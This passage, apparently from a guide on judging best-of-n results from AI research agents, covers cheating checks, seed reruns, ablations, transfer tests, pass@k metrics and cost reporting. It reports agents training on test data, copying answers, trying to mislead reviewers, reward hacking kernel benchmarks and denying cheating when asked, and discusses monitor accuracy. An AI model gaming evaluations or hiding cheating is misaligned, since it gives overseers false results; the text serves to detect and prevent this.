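| Read the winning code and log | Copied answers, made-up results, training on test data | Luck, subtle bugs, shortcuts that look like a normal method |
| Rerun with new random seeds | Lucky seeds, results that don't repeat | Cheats and bugs that work every time |
| Re-score with independent code | Scoring bugs, tampering with the scorer | Leaked answers, shortcuts in the data |
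| Remove components one at a time | Gains that don't come from the claimed idea | Errors that affect every version equally |
| Test on new data and other models | Shortcuts, overfitting, tricks that suit one model | Weaknesses that the new data share |

Reading the code starts with the places where the program gets its data and its score. Moukpe and colleagues automated part of this with an audit that looks for fixed numbers matching the reported result and for code that returns a preset value when something fails. The audit also checks whether the training logs contain enough steps, whether the error fell, whether a trained model of plausible size exists, and whether the logged score matches the submitted one. These checks are useful beyond their benchmark, but a legitimate method that involves no training would fail several of them.

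It also helps to have a description to compare the code with. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used one in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), the study discussed earlier of agents that correct undesirable behaviour in small models. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper about its method, without results. The system then locked the text so the agent couldn't change it. One language model checked the code for forbidden data and for help from larger models, and another checked that the code did what the agent's paper described.

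Asking the agent whether it cheated is not enough. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that analysing the models' written reasoning also missed some cases. The institute checks the runs behind its published results by hand.

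When a language model checks an attempt for cheating, the reliability of its verdict depends on how the attempt was chosen. Suppose the model flags 90% of cheating attempts and 5% of honest ones, and 4.1% of all attempts cheat. If it checks a randomly chosen attempt, a flag is right only 43% of the time. If it checks the winner of 16 attempts, and cheating attempts always beat honest ones, a flag is right 94% of the time. But a winner that passes the check still has a 9% chance of being a cheat, more than twice the 4.1% rate among all attempts.

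Rerunning the winning program with new seeds takes computing time but no further work by the agent. Suppose the winner scored 84% and the existing method 80%. Five reruns of the winner give 81.2, 80.1, 82.4, 79.6 and 81.7, which average 81.0 with a standard error of 0.5. If five reruns of the existing method average 80.0 with the same standard error, the winner's lead is 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.7. Most of the original 4-point lead was luck, and the rest may be too. The average should exclude the original 84 because the user chose that run for its high score.

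This matters most if the user wants a reusable method. Some seeds do produce better models, so someone who only needs one good model can keep the one trained with the lucky seed and test it on fresh examples.

A formula that adjusts the existing scores without changing their order can't correct for luck, but new measurements can change the ranking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, an agent that had been rewriting its own code added a rule penalizing scores far above those of other leading candidates. When the researchers replayed the rule over their test runs, it never changed which candidate the agent chose.

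To score the result independently, someone who hasn't seen the agent's scoring code writes a new scorer from the task description and runs it on the saved predictions. A quicker test is to give the original scorer random predictions, which would have exposed the AIRA2 bug.

A more thorough check is to have a fresh agent rebuild the whole method from a written description. Bertran and colleagues used it to expose scores that came from training on the validation examples, though it sometimes raised false alarms.

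Removing components from the winning method tests the explanation for its result. If the gain is credited to a new training objective, but the method scores just as well without it, the gain came from something else, perhaps longer training. If the gain disappears when the user removes a minor data-preparation step, that step may be leaking the answers. Two components that do the same job can both look useless when removed one at a time, because each makes up for the other's absence, so it's worth also removing both together.

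This check takes a lot of compute because every version needs several seeds. Testing a method with six components takes 35 training runs, five for the full method and five for each version with one component removed. Agents may already have done some of this work. Wen and colleagues found that their agents usually tested components this way and dropped the ones that didn't help. However, those tests used the same scores the agents were trying to raise, so they can't rule out that the method raises the score through a shortcut.

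### How winners fared on new data and other models

To expose shortcuts, new test data has to differ from the old in more than difficulty or date. Wen and colleagues included test questions that were harder or came from other sources, expecting these to reveal methods that exploited patterns in the data. In maths and programming, such methods scored well on those questions too, so the researchers recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

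They took two of the methods their agents had developed for predicting which chat replies people prefer and applied them to the maths and programming data, adjusting only numerical settings. The best-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker there. A method can therefore fail a transfer test because it needs something the new task doesn't provide, even if the original result was real.

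A large gain on small models doesn't guarantee a useful one at production scale. Another of the agents' leading methods had recovered 78% of the performance gap on the small models. The researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and helpfulness data, and the best version gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't get a clear enough preference signal from the model, and that asking for its preferences differently might work better.

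The August 2026 study has the most encouraging results. For each of ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, the agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers hid another benchmark from them. In all ten cases, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

Chen and colleagues then took the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and tested it in two more ways. First, a language model held conversations of up to five turns with the trained models and tried to provoke the bad behaviour. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every kind of behaviour and conversation length. Second, they applied the same methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements held. The first test is cleaner because nobody had used the conversations to choose a method.

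Using several benchmarks during the search seems to have been important. When the agents optimised for only one, the improvement didn't carry over.

The agents cheated in this study as well, but cheating never produced the winning result. A monitor and a follow-up review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. At that rate, a leaderboard of 150 independent methods would have a 97% chance of including at least one that cheated. Of the 39, 26 resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which gains little. The others copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer, and none of those reached the top three. Keeping the best result favours cheating only to the extent that cheating raises the score, and here a separate evaluator and a check of the code before training kept those gains small.

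The winning methods lowered scores for following instructions in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the study's safeguards were too coarse to catch this. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count. A user checking a winner should also test abilities that the agent had no reason to protect, with enough questions to detect a loss that would matter.

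Sometimes the best new test is the setting where the user will apply the result. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes such a test for GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. Agents made kernels faster in an isolated speed test, and the researchers then put them into complete programs for training models. They measured how much of the speed gain remained to identify reward hacking that the isolated test alone would have missed. The reward hacking rate was 55% over 38 cases for the original agent and 32% for its most improved successor.

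### When the winner fails a check

If the winner is disqualified, the runner-up shouldn't automatically replace it, because it may have the same fault. Both come from the same model working on the same task. In the pronoun task on AIRS-Bench, three runs all trained on the test data. Before choosing a new winner, the user should write down exactly what disqualified the first one and check every other attempt for it, starting with those that scored highest.

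The fix depends on the fault. If the scorer had a bug, the user can fix it and re-score every attempt, including the original winner, whose work may still be good. If the agent cheated in one attempt, the user can remove that attempt and rank the rest. If the winner had a lucky seed, the fair solution is to rerun the top three or four attempts with the same number of new seeds each and compare the averages. Rerunning only the winner would put it at a disadvantage, because the runner-up would keep its own lucky score.

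The new leader then has to pass the same checks. Its score is probably too high as well, because it is still one of the highest of the original n. The user needs to check it on test examples that were not used to reject the first winner.

If several top attempts share a fault, more attempts won't help until the user fixes the task, for example by blocking access to a public copy of the answers. The new attempts should start without any record of the old ones. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents cheated again on a different problem after seeing an accepted cheat, even when the shared record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen only an empty record.

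## Reporting a best-of-n result and judging someone else's

A winning result can pass every check and still mislead readers about the agent that produced it. Beating a published method is much stronger evidence of an agent's ability if it took one attempt than if it took 15. A best-of-n figure depends on the agent, the number of attempts and the selector, so readers can't tell from it alone how often a single attempt succeeds or what a user with a different selector would get.

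### One agent, three success rates

Take an agent that succeeds on half of its attempts at a task, and give it four independent attempts:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average success of one attempt (pass@1) | p | 50% |
| At least one success (coverage, or pass@4) | 1 − 0.5^4 | 94% |
| Success every time (pass^4, with a caret) | 0.5^4 | 6% |

The 94% is the relevant figure for a user who can check results and throw away the failures, though their success rate will be lower if their checks are sometimes wrong. A user who can't check has to take whatever the agent submits, so a single job has a 50% chance of being right. If they hand over four such jobs and one error would spoil the whole project, the project has a 6% chance of success.

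A risk assessor may ask whether an agent could break into a computer system at all. They need the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, given as many attempts as an attacker could make. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, so picking out a successful attempt is easy. An agent with an average success rate of 2% has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts.

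*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the at-least-one measure when a person can choose among several outputs, and the all-succeed measure for agents that work without a person in the loop. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) calls the at-least-one measure "dangerously misleading" for agents in production. Its example is an agent with a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries but only about a 34% chance of succeeding all three times. Both figures match a 70% success rate per try (1 − 0.3^3 and 0.7^3), so the gap between them adds no information beyond that rate. For one task and independent attempts, all three measures can be calculated from p.

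Repeated runs provide more information when they cover many tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, and the agent succeeded on 19.5% of attempts. If all tasks were equally hard, it would have solved 82% of them at least once and practically none every time. In fact, it solved 35% at least once and 8% every time. It never solved 83 of the tasks, sometimes solved 35, and always solved 10. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into the same three groups. These counts are a good short summary of repeated runs because extra attempts mainly help with tasks the agent sometimes solves.

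The choice of measure can decide whether an improvement appears. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared an open model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. The average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the kind of business. With five attempts, the difference in coverage was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it almost vanished. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, which greatly helps a user who runs it once but hardly helps one who runs it 20 times and can recognise a success.

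On easy tasks, the at-least-one measure no longer distinguishes between good models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, grouped into families of four related questions. The top five models all scored 100% on the at-least-one measure, but between 80.5% and 92.4% on the all-succeed measure. The researchers built the families from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the models would probably fail less often on ordinary simple questions.

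Counting groups of attempts in a pilot gives an estimate of the all-succeed rate, as it does for coverage. With c successes in m attempts, the estimate for n attempts is C(c, n)/C(m, n). *AgentWorld* (2026) applies this to eight successes in ten trials. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure, so the estimated all-succeed rate for eight attempts is 2.2%, while the estimated coverage is 100%. Both estimates are crude because n is so close to m. Nine successes would have raised the all-succeed estimate to 20%, and ten to 100%. If p is 80%, the true all-succeed rate is 17%. A common shortcut, (c/m)^n, is too high on average, as Milletarì and Kundu explain, and at the same p it would average 29% over many pilots of ten attempts.

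### How much labour an agent should get

METR staff think that many published scores are too low. In the post on benchmark scores discussed earlier, joelbkr argues that benchmarks often give agents far less labour than people would put into the same work. An agent has enough labour if it can keep spending tokens until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would cost.

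On PostTrainBench, the only human comparison is the version of each model that its developer trained for release. Even an agent working the full ten hours would spend orders of magnitude less on tokens than the developer spent on that version. More tokens alone might not close the gap, because the agent also has only one graphics processor. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, the benchmark's creator estimates that a person would need a few hours per problem. That is hundreds of dollars of work, while an agent's run costs a few dollars at most. On PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers from scratch, the human experts had four times as long as the agents.

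Garikaparthi and colleagues draw a different lesson from ResearchGym, where the best attempts scored about twice the average. They call this a "capability-reliability gap", meaning that the agent can occasionally do the work, but not reliably. To test whether a larger budget would help, they resumed the best attempt at each task with another 12 hours and $10. The results did not improve, because the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. They also told the agent the main idea behind the published method. On two tasks it implemented the idea but still scored below the older methods that came with the tasks. These results suggest that poor execution limited the agent more than a lack of time or ideas did.

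These findings conflict less than they seem to. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave more time to attempts that had already stalled, but didn't try 30 fresh ones, which might have raised the best score further. METR's staff are right that a score obtained for $10 is a poor guide to what $1,000 would buy. The ResearchGym team is right about users who can afford only one attempt or can't recognise a good one. ResearchGym lets the agent call the official grader, so a simple program could pick the best of three attempts. Someone with a new research problem has no such grader, so extra attempts help only to the extent that their own selector can identify the better ones.

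EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on the FrontierML benchmark when they had more computing power and data.

What counts as an equal budget depends on the unit. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, had three people with machine-learning PhDs, or studying for one, start on each of four papers. After a week, only the one who had made the most progress continued. On three of the papers, that person's work ran to 48 hours. Suppose the other two had each worked for 12 hours, and that such people cost $100 an hour. The human side then used three attempts, 72 hours and $7,200 per paper. A 12-hour run by OpenAI's o1 cost about $400, plus $66 for a language model to grade it. The last column assumes that one run in ten matches the best human result:

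| What is equal | Agent runs | Agent hours | Cost | Chance that at least one run matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 3 | 36 | $1,398 | 27% |
| Hours | 6 | 72 | $2,796 | 47% |
| Money | 15 | 180 | $6,990 | 79% |

Money is the best unit for someone deciding whether to hire a person or run an agent. Hours matter less than they appear to, because 15 agents working at the same time can finish in half a day. Comparing equal numbers of attempts is right for someone who wants to know how an agent's typical attempt compares with a person's.

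### Comparisons that mix different figures

PaperBench reports a score of 41.4% for humans on three papers, compared with 26.6% for o1. The human figure is the best of three people's results, while o1's is an average over repeated runs. If people's scores on the same paper had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three would be about 8.5 points above the human average, which is more than half of the gap. The participants could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so the figure describes people with AI help. A longer run would probably not have let o1 catch up. It was ahead of the humans in the early hours, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour of a 36-hour run.

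A fair comparison would compare the average human with the average run, or the best of three humans with the best of three runs. In the second case, the human and the run should be selected by the same rule. Starace and colleagues graded everyone's work after a week to choose which human would continue, so the equivalent for agents would be to grade three runs early and continue only the one with the highest score.

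*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) reports the best of eight trials per agent on seven research competitions. A score of 0 matches the competition's basic method, and 100 matches the winning human entry. The top agent, running Google's gemini-exp-1206, averaged 9.3. Most trials were limited to five hours and 50 steps. Because 9.3 reflects the best of eight trials, a single trial would score lower on average. The human score is also a maximum, taken over all the teams that entered.

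One task also had a large effect on the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged −5.2, far behind Gemini, because it scored −94.7 on a task about making a model forget certain data. On the other six tasks, Claude averaged 9.7 and Gemini 9.9. A table showing only the overall averages would make two similar agents look very different.

Single-run scores also depend partly on luck. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, and an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. A developer could therefore run an agent ten times, publish the highest score and call it a single-run result. For one agent, that would mean reporting 37.0% when its average was 34.4%.

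"Best of five runs" could mean either the best complete run through the benchmark or the best attempt at each task. The second gives a much higher score (52.9% for this agent).

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for an agent with a typical amount of variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. With that many runs, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. These figures apply to differences on the same 500 tasks. To find out whether an agent is better at this kind of work in general, researchers would also need more tasks.

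### What to report

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting the average, at-least-one and all-succeed rates together, as do Milletarì and Kundu. A best-of-n result needs several more facts:

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Number of complete attempts per task (n) | To tell a lucky result from a typical one |
| Budget per attempt: hours, hardware, model fees and step limits | To compare the agent with a person or another agent |
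| Average and spread over all attempts, with failures included | To know what one attempt would give |
| The selector, and the data it saw | To judge whether their own selector could do as well |
| The oracle figure, if known | To see whether the agent or the selector is the weak point |
| Attempts and tasks discarded, and the reasons | To spot failures that dropped out of the total |
| Total cost, including failed attempts and selection | To plan a budget |
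| Cost per accepted success | To compare best-of-n with other ways of doing the work |
| A confidence interval from resampling tasks | To know how far the result might change on similar tasks |

Checking what n counts is also worthwhile, because evaluation code can treat each test of a single program as a separate attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a case where this error produced a pass@5 of 98%, although the only attempt had failed, passing just four of its ten tests.

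The cost per accepted success is:

**(cost of all attempts + cost of selection) / number of kept attempts that are truly successes**

If the selector keeps a wrong result, that result adds to the cost but not to the number of successes. The calculation therefore needs a reliable check of the kept results, or at least of a sample of them.

Resampling tasks means drawing as many tasks as the original set contains, at random and allowing repeats. Each drawn task keeps all its attempts and the selector's choice. The result is recomputed for each of a thousand such samples, and the range containing the middle 95% of these results is the 95% confidence interval. If several tasks come from the same source, such as one code repository, drawing whole sources is safer.

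Treating every attempt as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each task, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 2.5 points that way, when the correct value was 7.3.

### Taking apart a claim of 80%

Suppose a developer announces that an agent "solves 80% of tasks with eight attempts". If all tasks are equally hard, a per-attempt success rate of 18% is enough to reach that figure. If the agent always solves the same 80% of tasks, its per-attempt rate is 80% and the other seven attempts add nothing. The claim is true of both agents, so a careful reader asks for more. These are the answers:

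| Fact supplied | Tasks solved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The claim as announced | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| The developer left out five tasks on which no attempt produced a submission | 40 of 55 | 73% |
| On three tasks, every passing attempt had copied the answers | 37 of 55 | 67% |
| The developer picked the winners with hidden tests, and a judge without those tests picks a correct attempt on only 30 tasks | 30 of 55 | 55% |
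| A single attempt per task succeeds 35% of the time | about 19 of 55 | 35% |
| All eight attempts succeed on eight tasks | 8 of 55 | 15% |

The first two corrections apply to everyone. After that, the right figure depends on the user. Someone with tests as good as the developer's can expect about 67%, and someone who must rely on the judge about 55%. The last two rows matter to a user who will run the agent once, and to one who needs it to work every time.

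With 55 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around the 55% runs from about 41% to 68%, and it applies to the user's tasks only if they resemble the developer's.

At $105 per attempt, the 440 attempts cost $46,200, or $1,540 per accepted success, excluding the judge's fees. One attempt per task would have cost $5,775 and produced about 19 successes, at roughly $300 each. The other seven attempts per task added 11 successes at about $3,700 each. Eight attempts per task would still leave 25 tasks unsolved, compared with about 36 with single attempts. The user would receive nothing on five of those 25 and wrong results on up to 20, and would have to find out which results were wrong.

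A rival agent that solves 50% of the same 55 tasks with one attempt each would be the better choice for a user who can run only one attempt per task, even though its advertised score is 30 points lower.
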